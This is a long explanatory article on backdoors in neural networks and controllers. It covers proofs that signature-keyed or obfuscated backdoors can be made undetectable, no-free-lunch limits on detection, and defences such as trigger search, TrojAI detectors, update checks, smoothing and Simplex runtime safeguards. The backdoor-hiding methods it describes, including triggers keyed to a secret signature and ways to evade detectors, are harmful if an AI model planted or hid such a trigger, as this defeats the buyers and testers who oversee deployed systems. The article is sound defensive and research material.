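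"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, given a secure digital signature scheme, a malicious trainer could use any training procedure to produce models with a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying them. Software companies use digital signatures to show that an update really comes from them. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would therefore have forged a signature, which no efficient tester can do, however they choose their queries.

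Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. A tester with unlimited computing power could find an input on which the outputs differ by trying every input, so the guarantee holds only against testers with realistic resources.

The result goes further than the counting argument in two ways. First, the holder of the key can turn any input into a triggering one with a small change, so the attacker doesn't need one rare pattern. Second, seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. After an accident, an investigator who recovered the triggering input could replay that failure, but could not use that input to produce a trigger for another situation.

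Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true in the worst case, since no efficient output-only test can rule out every backdoor. The backdoors in BadNets and the physical experiments may still be detectable, because those networks learned from poisoned examples and nothing stopped the backdoor from affecting other outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data would probably not produce a backdoor undetectable to someone with full access.

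The physical setting may also make such an attack harder. A file or network message can deliver the exact bits of a signature, but a sticker's appearance to a camera changes with distance, light and focus. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some disturbance, so using a camera doesn't guarantee protection. Still, the result seems more directly relevant to digital inputs, such as a message from another vehicle or a command from a factory server, than to road signs.

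### Would the weights settle the question?

In this case, an inspector with access to the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the model. But the inspector still could not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Other results extend undetectability to testers who can see all the weights, and so also to those who can see only outputs, since anyone with the weights can compute the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one such result for networks with a single hidden layer of random features, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this setting avoids the difficulties of deeper networks, where each layer affects the next, and that the original work included no tests on a real architecture.

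In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to plant undetectable backdoors in networks trained by any method, but only if honest suppliers also scramble their finished networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets, but the technique is far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

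In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a limit on detection for a class of deep networks. The total variation distance between the complete descriptions of clean and backdoored models, weights included, is at most about √(m/n), where n is the number of input values and m is the smaller number to which the first layer reduces them. If the first layer turns a million values into 100, the formula gives 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At that distance, no detector could be right more than about 50.5% of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

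A backdoor can exist with almost nothing to detect because the malicious supplier differs from an honest one mostly in what they know. In these networks, even honest models contain pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such pairs efficiently without secret knowledge. The malicious supplier knows a secret change that produces such a pair from any input.

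This backdoor lets an attacker change an input a great deal while the output hardly changes, which could hide something the network ought to notice. The usual kind does the reverse, as when a small sticker makes a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The theorem also requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs in a limited range. Many networks in use don't meet these conditions.

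Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a flaw in one of the 2022 results for testers who see the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't examine whether someone without the key could find equally good adversarial examples. In their lattice-based construction, someone without the key can, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

Attempts to extend proofs of undetectability to ordinary modern networks have so far only partly succeeded. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences based on inspecting the weights failed against its backdoor, and gives a formal proof for an idealised setting. It offers no guarantee for real trained networks, because nobody has a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed.

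*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes two gaps in its tests of the 2022 construction. The tests compared responses to fixed sets of clean inputs, so they did not cover a tester who chooses queries based on earlier answers. They also examined the model at a single moment. In use, the attacker would apply the same secret change repeatedly, and a log of the inputs might reveal the repetition, so a backdoor that is undetectable before deployment could still be noticed later.

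### When the tester has the suspicious input

The cryptographic result concerns a tester who must judge a model without having seen a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the input-level task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function that answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
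3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender's error in this game is at most on the order of d × ε, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how complicated the allowed functions are by the largest number of inputs to which they can give every possible combination of answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion (ε = 10⁻⁹), the error is at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

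The defence uses the function's answers to other random inputs to predict the correct answer to the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's actual answer. A very rare backdoor hardly ever affects the samples, so its rarity helps the defender here.

The defence uses only outputs and knowledge of the class of functions, but it may take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for some simple classes, such as small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all programs of moderate size, even if the defender can read the program.

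The result depends on the trigger in step 2 being random, because an attacker who could choose both the function and the trigger could make an altered function indistinguishable from an original one. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the result is encouraging for run-time checks in principle but doesn't guarantee that any existing detector works.

### No detector for every attack

Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector can work without any assumptions about the task or the attack, unless there are very few possible training examples. This is a "no-free-lunch" theorem, meaning that no single method can succeed on every problem.

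In their setting, a training set has N examples, and the attacker may have replaced a share of them with examples from another distribution. The detector has to determine whether this happened. It may be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, for every pair of clean and malicious distributions whose TV is at least 1 − β. With β = 0.01, the distributions are at least 0.99 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which ought to make the task easy. If |X| is the number of possible training examples, the detector needs

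N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √((ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

Take α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a million possible examples. Then ln 0.2 = −1.609 and β|X| − 1 = 9,999, so

N ≥ −0.80 + √(0.65 + 9,999 × 1.609) ≈ 126

With a smaller training set, every detector has an error above 10% for at least one pair of distributions. N is the number of examples used to train the network, so the bound applies no matter how many queries the tester sends.

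The reason is similar to the birthday problem, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Suppose each clean example is equally likely to be any of a million possibilities, while malicious ones come from just 10,000 of them, which the attacker picked at random and the tester doesn't know. Until the same malicious example turns up twice, the poisoned set looks like a clean one. Repeats become likely after roughly √10,000 = 100 malicious examples, which is close to the 126 from the formula.

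The required N grows with the square root of the number of possible examples, and that number is enormous for images. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the test needs at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for handwritten digits and 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. The actual collections have about 60,000 to 70,000 images each. Even the shop robot's controller, with five input numbers of 16 bits each, would need about 44 billion examples, not counting the wheel speeds.

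### Why less information doesn't help

The theorem is about a detector with access to the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean data. A buyer who has only the finished network has less information, and an output-only tester has even less.

The well-informed detector can imitate any of these testers. It can train a network on the data, draw any number of clean examples, send the tester's queries and apply the tester's rule to the outputs. If an output-only test had an error of at most 10% for every allowed pair of distributions, the detector imitating it would have the same error, which would contradict the theorem. Extra clean validation data doesn't help, because the theorem's detector is already given the full clean distribution.

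Positive results don't carry over in the same way. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. With 16 possible examples, 10% of the data poisoned and β = 0.01, their formula guarantees an error below 10% from about 75,000 training examples. But this guarantee is for a detector that can count the training examples, and a tester who sees only the network's outputs might not be able to recover those counts.

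### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a detector that works for every allowed pair of distributions, but it doesn't show that detection fails for any particular task. The clean data in the proof are spread evenly over all possibilities, so most of the "images" would look like random noise with random labels. Photographs of road signs are far more regular, and a detector can use that regularity. The definition also doesn't require the replaced examples to make the network do anything harmful, so a tester who cares only about dangerous behaviour has a narrower task than the one the theorem proves impossible.

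A small example in the paper does involve harm. Pichler and colleagues used a detector that examined two-dimensional data along only one direction, which the attacker knew. The attacker replaced about half of 150 examples with mislabelled ones whose values along that direction had the same distribution as before. This moved the trained classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05. A detector that examined a second direction might have caught the change, but the attacker could then have prepared for that detector instead.

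Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they cite the successful detectors in the literature as evidence. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attack or the data, whether or not its developers state them. Neural Cleanse, for instance, assumes a small patch and a favoured class, and MNTD assumes that its shadow models resemble the suspect network.

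*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) supports this from a neighbouring field, the detection of inputs unlike the training data. It proves a more general no-free-lunch theorem, under which uniform detection is impossible if normal and abnormal data can concentrate on almost any separate regions. Pichler and colleagues link the two fields by showing that, if OOD detection is learnable for a given set of distributions, a tester with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions exactly. The tester must rule out some distributions in advance, which knowledge of the machine can justify. Readings from a temperature sensor in a cold store, for example, have a limited range and can't jump by 40 degrees in a second.

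In the mystery-shopping test by Berta and colleagues, the authority can choose data and a network design that make backdoors easier to detect. They write that the provider could still use an open-ended variety of unfamiliar inputs as triggers, and that someone may find a better way to hide a backdoor than the one they tried.

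## Testing controllers and deciding whether to deploy

Most output-only detectors were designed for classifiers. Someone testing a controller can still search for a trigger or look for a backdoor's side effects, but the controller outputs continuous commands, so the tester looks for a harmful outcome instead of a target class and examines runs instead of images.

### From images to runs

For a controller without memory, such as the shop robot's, each query is a single state, meaning the measurements the controller receives at one moment. For a controller with memory, each query is a sequence of states, as described earlier.

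A tester can send these queries in two ways. In a replay, a trusted controller drives while the tester records the states, and the suspect controller then receives the recording, but its commands don't move the robot. Every controller therefore gets identical inputs. In a closed-loop run, the suspect drives, either in a simulator or on the real machine with someone ready to stop it. Even two clean controllers soon follow slightly different paths, so the tester has to compare outcomes, such as docking time or the smallest distance to an obstacle, instead of individual commands. Doing both is worthwhile because a replay doesn't show where a wrong command leads, and a closed-loop run makes it hard to find the command that went wrong.

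MNTD carries over to replays fairly easily. The tester trains shadow controllers instead of shadow classifiers and joins each one's commands for the same states into a list, so ten states and two wheel speeds give 20 numbers. If the commands have different units, such as degrees of steering and newtons of braking, the tester should divide each by its usual spread so that neither dominates. The tester also has to draw the random backdoors differently. Each backdoored shadow controller could get a random region of the floor and a random factor that scales its wheel speeds there, instead of a patch and a target label. The tuned queries need limits too, because tuning might otherwise produce a position outside the building, which a tester could send over a cable but could not stage with the real robot. There appear to be no published error rates for MNTD on controllers, so anyone who builds this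 version will have to measure them.

Neural Cleanse is harder to adapt because, as Younesi and colleagues point out, it relies on discrete labels and pixel triggers, and a controller that works from positions and headings has neither.

### Comparing commands over the same run

Suppose the buyer of a shop robot has logs from an older controller that it trusts. The buyer trains three reference controllers on those logs and replays one recording of the robot driving straight at the charger. Younesi and colleagues' network imitates a rule that sets the forward speed to 0.2 times the remaining distance. The table below gives speeds in centimetres per second. The reference speeds are invented, and the suspect controller has the stopping backdoor, which cuts the speed by about 90% once the robot is within 10 cm of the charger on this path.

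| Distance to charger | Reference controllers | Their mean | Suspect | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| 12 cm | 2.3, 2.5, 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.35 | 0.5 |
| 9 cm | 1.9, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 16.2 |
| 6 cm | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 10.8 |

The deviation is the distance between the suspect's command and the references' mean, divided by the references' standard deviation, which is 0.1 in every row. The suspect's commands are normal at 15 and 12 cm, then differ from the references' mean by more than ten standard deviations.

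To set a threshold, the tester can score every controller, including the suspect, by its largest deviation from all the others. If the suspect is clean and came from the same process as the n references, each of the n + 1 controllers is equally likely to have the highest score. If the tester flags the suspect only when it has the highest score, the false-positive rate is 1/(n + 1), which is 25% with three references, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. A real supplier will have used different data and settings, so the true rate will be higher unless the tester also varies the data and settings used to train the references.

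A test that checks only the largest deviation can miss a small, lasting bias. Suppose a suspect steers half a standard deviation too far left at each of 100 steps. No single step looks odd, but the signed deviations add up to 50 standard deviations, whereas 100 independent errors would typically add up to about 10 in either direction. A learned controller tends to repeat its errors in similar states, so the tester should take the normal range of this sum from the references too.

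This comparison doesn't require guessing the trigger's form, but it covers only the recorded states. It works here because the trigger surrounds the charger and every docking run passes through it.

### Searching for a harmful sequence

To look beyond recorded runs, a tester can actively try to make the controller fail. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, do this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, using a simulator and no access to the weights. The tester controls the agent's surroundings, for example an opposing robot, and looks for a sequence of the opponent's actions that makes the agent's reward collapse. The score of a sequence is

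Q = Σ γ^(t−1) (−r_t)

where r_t is the agent's reward at step t and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 1 and −5 give a score of −1 − 0.9 + 4.05 = 2.15, while three rewards of 1 give −2.71. A higher score means more damage. The search builds a tree of possible sequences:

1. It picks the opponent's next action, sometimes at random from the whole range and otherwise close to the most damaging action so far. If it has tried pushes of 0, 4 and 10 newtons and 4 did the most damage, "close" means between 2 and 7, the values nearer to 4 than to the other two.
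2. It simulates the agent's response and continues the run for a fixed number of steps.
3. It passes the most damaging result back up the tree, so that later attempts concentrate on that branch.
4. It replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated robots racing past an opponent and on an agent that manages a simulated mobile-phone network. They ran each search with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of searches that found a working trigger, next to random search and *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method that trains a second agent to provoke the first:

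| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger works with medium frequency | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The searches found no triggers in benign agents. For the humanoid, the method needed an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

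However, the 500 seeds are separate searches rather than separate backdoored agents, so the 99.7% measures how reliably the search works on the agents in the experiment. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors that someone else might plant. The four-legged robot's trigger was also easy to find, since random search found one more than half the time.

The search also depends on how the tester defines harm. If a warehouse robot is rewarded for each delivery, whether or not the parcel reaches the right customer, a backdoor that misdirects parcels won't lower its reward. The tester can add a rule for each harmful outcome, such as a fall or a wrong delivery, but only for the outcomes they anticipate.

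Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with other seeds. In the hardest phone-network case, each search missed 26.5% of the time, so three independent searches would all miss 1.9% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because success rates varied considerably and some agents may be harder to search than others. An attacker can also prepare for the search. *PolicyCleanse* concedes that its method is sensitive to such preparation, but argues that preparing makes the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

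### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds

The TrojAI programme ran competitions on larger collections of agents, all in simulation. As Reese and colleagues describe, the test teams planted triggers that could arise in the environment itself:

- In Randomized LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding squares of lava. If five lava squares in its view form a cross, it walks into one of them.
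- In Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object it saw earlier and walk to a matching one. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that is out of sight by the time the agent chooses, so it has to remember the trigger too.
- In Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled vehicle with a 360-degree LiDAR drives to a target. If other moving objects flank or tail it, it heads for an obstacle instead.

| Round | Agents | Detectors counted | Their mean AUC |
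|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages overstate the detectors' overall performance, because they include only detectors that had already met a performance threshold. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were right 94.9% of the time on agents with lower rewards in clean episodes, but only 85.4% of the time on agents with higher rewards. The second figure is more relevant to deployment, because a supplier will normally deliver a competent agent.

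The reinforcement-learning detectors that Reese and colleagues describe in detail use weights or gradients, which a tester with only outputs does not have. One measures how slight changes to each input affect an agent's choices and its internal estimate of future reward. A clean agent near lava reacts strongly against stepping into it, but a backdoored one may not, even with no trigger in view. This detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the original LavaWorld and 0.98 on the randomised version without retuning.

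A tester who receives scores for each action could approximate part of this measurement by changing the agent's inputs one at a time. An agent in LavaWorld sees 7 × 7 squares with three values each, or 147 numbers, so this would take 148 queries per state, including one for the unchanged input. But agents usually don't output their estimate of future reward, and it is unclear how well the detector would work without it.

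There is therefore little evidence on output-only detection for controllers. Chen and colleagues compare nine defences, and only three, including their own, need no access to the model's parameters. Of the other two, one comes from supervised learning and one cleans the agent's observations instead of judging the agent. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, showed on the Atari game Breakout that existing cleaning methods struggle when the trigger looks like a normal part of the game. Their alternative monitors the agent's neurons while it plays, which requires access to the network's internals.

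### Acting on the verdict

A test result changes the probability of a backdoor, but the decision also depends on how much harm a backdoor could do. A simple rule is to deploy if

p × a × H < B

where p is the probability of a backdoor after testing, a is the chance that someone activates it and gets past the safeguards, H is the cost of the resulting harm, and B is the benefit of using this network over the best alternative. As an invented example, take p = 0.5%, a = 10% and H = $20 million, which gives an expected loss of $10,000. A second test that lowers p to 0.14% reduces the loss to $2,800. A safeguard that lowers a to 1% reduces it to $1,000. The safeguard also works against backdoors that no output-only test can find.

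When a network passes, the operator should record exactly which version was tested and the runs and simulator used, and repeat the test after every update. It makes sense to begin deployment at low speeds with no people nearby, because the first weeks of service also test the network in conditions that the simulator may have got wrong.

If a test flags a network, the network stays out of service while the tester tries to reproduce the failure. If a search found a harmful sequence, the tester should replay it on the reference controllers. If those controllers fail too, the search has probably found a difficult situation rather than a backdoor. If only the suspect network fails, the buyer has good reason to reject it, whether the cause is sabotage or poor training. A repaired version from the supplier needs a complete new test, because the repair may work only on the sequence the buyer reported.

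If a score falls near the threshold or two tests give different results, the tester needs a different kind of evidence. Repeating the same queries will reduce random variation but not an error built into the test. The tester could ask the supplier for the network's output scores in place of labels, for the training records or for the weights. If the supplier refuses and a failure could injure someone, the buyer should treat the network as flagged.

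### If the supplier provides the weights

Testers with access to the weights can use two more kinds of test. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights, and trigger inversion uses gradients to reconstruct a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis fast and most effective on small models for which the tester has clean and backdoored examples, a description that fits many controllers quite well.

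The results of a simple linear classifier of weights vary widely from task to task. It reached an AUC of 0.99 in one TrojAI image-recognition round and 1.00 on the original LavaWorld, but only 0.52 in an object-detection round where the best competing method reached 0.93. It is also less accurate on networks trained from different random starting weights, because the same function can appear with its neurons in a different order. On a set of digit classifiers, sorting the weights before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Pruning or quantizing a network can hide a backdoor's traces or imitate them, so a buyer should ask for the weights from before this step as well as the final ones.

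Trigger inversion was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, particularly on larger models. It takes more computation, and it assumes that the trigger is consistent and small in terms of the features the network uses. Triggers such as a robot's position or the movement of nearby cars may not fit that assumption.

The buyer should also get the full network definition and the surrounding software. Reese and colleagues consider a backdoor hidden in a network's structure relatively easy to find, because any departure from a well-known design needs an explanation. In the shop robot, a reviewer should question the unexplained second network that multiplies the wheel speeds, even if its weights look normal.

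### Checking an update against its predecessor

To check an update, MIST, the method in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, runs clean test data through the old and new versions and records how the values inside each layer are distributed. To find out what is normal, the tester repeatedly trains a model on clean data, updates it with more clean data and measures the change. MIST then measures how far the suspect update lies from these clean ones:

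D² = (d − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (d − μ)

Here d lists the changes from the suspect update, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the changes from clean updates. With only one measurement, D is the number of standard deviations between the suspect update's change and the clean mean. If clean updates produce a change of 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, an update with a change of 0.19 has D = 4.5.

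Across four datasets and eight attacks, MIST was right 95% of the time on average after one update and 89% of the time after several. If its error rate were the same for clean and backdoored updates, an operator who updates monthly would get a false alarm about every 20 months, which is tolerable. But the tests used classifiers rather than controllers, and the method assumes that the original model was clean, so a backdoor in the first version would become part of the baseline.

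### Removing a backdoor

Repairing a suspect network may look cheaper than replacing it. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of attack success it removes multiplied by the fraction of accuracy it keeps. If a repair lowers attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947 = 0.85. On traffic-sign classifiers, plain weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52, while a trained method that corrects the network's internal activity reached at least 0.94. The best entry on the programme's leaderboard for large language models reached 0.52.

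Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may survive and the defender can't be certain the model is clean. For a moving machine, even 0.85 is poor, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable trigger. The repair also changes the network, so the buyer has to repeat the ordinary safety tests. A clean replacement, if available, is usually better.

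### Provenance and verified training

A simple precaution is to check that the installed network is the one that passed the test. The tester computes a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and the machine checks the file against it at every start. If the hash covers all the control software and the attacker can't alter the check, this would catch the kind of attack that Younesi and colleagues assume, in which someone adds a malicious network during deployment or a remote update. It would also catch an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, in which someone downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name.

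A hash can't show that the original network was clean. For that, the buyer needs to know how the supplier trained it. With the data, code and settings, an independent laboratory could train the network again and compare the result with the delivered one. The two won't normally match exactly, because training involves random choices, unless the supplier recorded all of them. If the supplier's data was poisoned, the retrained network will have the same backdoor and the comparison won't reveal it. Verified training therefore protects against changes to the training procedure, but someone still has to inspect the data and any pre-trained models. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models that suppliers commonly use.

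### Adding noise at run time

An operator can also try to disrupt the trigger while the machine is running. One way is to send the network many noisy copies of each input and use the most common label, a technique known as randomised smoothing. It comes with a guarantee that holds for any classifier, including a backdoored one. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning label appears with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

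R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winning label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. A faint overlay that changes each value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a size of 0.55, so the guarantee covers it. A white 5-by-5 sticker on a dark greyscale image has a size of 5. Covering it at the same p would require a σ of about 2.1, more than twice the full brightness range, which would make the image unrecognisable. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the operator knows that the trigger is faint. TrojAI teams also tried blurring, which can weaken sharp patterns but gives no such guarantee.

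Noise can help more when the trigger is a narrow set of states. Suppose the shop robot has stalled at (342, 346), and the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 cm to each position coordinate. Only about 13% of the noisy copies land in the trigger square, so the median speed command is close to the normal 1.8 cm per second and the robot moves again. If the square were two metres wide, nearly all the copies would land inside it and the noise would not help. Adding this much noise would also be unwise in a narrow aisle. In both examples, the defence works only if the trigger's size is limited, and the attacker chooses that size.

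### Safeguards that don't depend on the network

The most dependable protection is runtime assurance, which limits what the machine can do, whatever command the network returns. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known version, a complex controller normally operates the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly checked controller before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover.

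For a car approaching an obstacle, the monitor has to switch while there is still room to brake. If the car travels at speed v, the monitor checks every T seconds, the network could accelerate at up to a₁ before the next check, and the brakes can slow the car at a₂, the required distance is

vT + ½a₁T² + (v + a₁T)² / (2a₂)

At 50 km/h, with T = 0.1 s, a₁ = 3 m/s² and a₂ = 6 m/s², this distance is 1.4 + 16.8 = 18.2 metres, plus a margin for sensor error and brake delay. The calculation assumes that the network does the worst thing possible until the next check, so it holds whether or not the network has a backdoor.

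The monitor needs a reliable distance to the obstacle. If it takes that distance from the suspect network, a backdoor that hides a delivery rider from the planner will hide the rider from the monitor too. A separate radar with simple signal processing would give the monitor independent information. Two cameras feeding networks from the same supplier would not be independent sources, because the same poisoned data could have affected both networks.

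A safeguard also covers only the harms it was designed to prevent. A speed limit near the charger would stop the version of the shop robot's backdoor that makes it accelerate, but not the version that makes it stall. To catch stalling, the operator would need an alarm that goes off when the robot makes no progress. An arm can drop a part without exceeding any speed or force limit. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example on a motorway or in the middle of a chemical process. An attacker who only wants to interrupt production might use the backdoor to set off the safeguard repeatedly.

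Plan2Cleanse includes a more flexible safeguard, which replaces the agent's action when the opponent's move resembles a known trigger. It simulates several alternatives and picks the one with the best expected reward. Under attack, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. The four-legged robot's win rate reached 31.3%, less than the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the agent. Each replacement took about 26 milliseconds in the phone network, but the robots needed about 2,000 simulated steps per decision. The safeguard can act only on triggers that the earlier search found, so it can't substitute for a limit that applies to every command.

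### What official guidance asks for

Nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure who use AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It warns that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software to cause wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. It recommends that owners examine their vendors' role, test models continuously, build in oversight and failsafes, and include AI in their incident response plans.

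CISA also warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, which is a reason against using a run-time detector that goes off several times a day. It warns too that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which would make it unsafe to switch off a suspect network. Some modern industrial controllers, CISA notes, run small pre-trained models themselves, including to keep equipment in a known safe state. A buyer should check for this, since a safeguard that contains a supplied network may need the same scrutiny as the controller it is supposed to limit.

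Binding rules address the same risk in general terms. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas and electricity supply. Cars mostly come under separate approval rules, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires their manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from suppliers. Neither text sets a required error rate for backdoor tests, so the buyer must still decide how much evidence is enough.

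Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test AI before it enters critical use. They also advise combining several defences because none is sufficient alone. The table below applies this advice to different levels of access and harm, assuming the network has passed the available tests. A flagged network stays out of service in every case, and an unclear result moves the decision one column to the right.

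| What the buyer can access | Worst case is downtime or damaged goods | Someone could be injured | People could die or lose an essential service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished machine's behaviour | Supervised runs in service conditions, then deploy with speed limits | Deploy only if independent safeguards cover every dangerous command | Use only for advice that people check |
| Commands or scores, and a simulator | Compare with reference controllers, then deploy | Add repeated trigger searches, independent safeguards and a gradual start | Ask for the weights; without them, deploy only if the safeguards alone keep people safe |
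| Weights, software and clean data | Add weight analysis | Add trigger inversion, and keep the output tests and safeguards | Add an outside review, and require safeguards that are sufficient alone |
| All of these, plus training records and a trusted earlier version | Check each update against the earlier version | Repeat the output tests and trigger searches after each update | Retrain independently on inspected data where possible, and keep the safeguards |
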